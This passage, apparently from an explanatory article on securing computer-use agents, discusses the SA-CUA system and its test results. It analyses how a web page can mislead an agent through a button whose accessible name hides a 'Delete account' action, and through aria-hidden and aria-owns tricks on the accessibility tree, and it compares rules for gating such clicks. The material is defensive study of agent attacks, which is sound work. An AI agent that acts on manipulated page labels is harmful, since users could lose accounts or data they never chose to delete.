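False or manipulative wording cannot influence the proposed rules. The system later checks some rules against the real text, but this check can only remove permission. In one set of tests with Qwen3.8-27B, agents using SA-CUA completed 86.2% of their tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system, and no attacks succeeded.

SA-CUA would still allow the click on the example button, because the website's operator wrote both the name and the visible label, which puts the button in a trusted part of the screen. Seip and colleagues assume that trusted websites are not under attack, and their rules check who controls a part of the page, not whether its labels are accurate. The planning model's screenshot would at least show "Delete account".

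Removing names doesn't make the accessibility tree fully reliable either. Seip and colleagues point out that `aria-hidden` removes elements from the tree and that `aria-owns` can move an element under a different parent. A rule that trusts everything inside one container could then apply to an element from elsewhere on the page. The system hides everything by default, so an element missing from the tree stays hidden, which may stop the agent from finishing but does not expose it to an attack.

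A rule can also look at what the click is about to do. If the page sends `DELETE /account` when someone presses the button, software between the browser and the website could hold that request until the user agrees. This takes more work, because each site has its own requests, but the button's name no longer matters. The table compares the rules for the example:

| Rule | What happens when the agent clicks |
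|---|---|
| Ask if the name contains "delete" | no question, and the account is gone |
| Ask if the name or visible text contains "delete" | the user gets a question |
| Block clicks outside trusted parts of the screen | the click goes ahead |
| Hold any request that deletes an account | the user gets a question |
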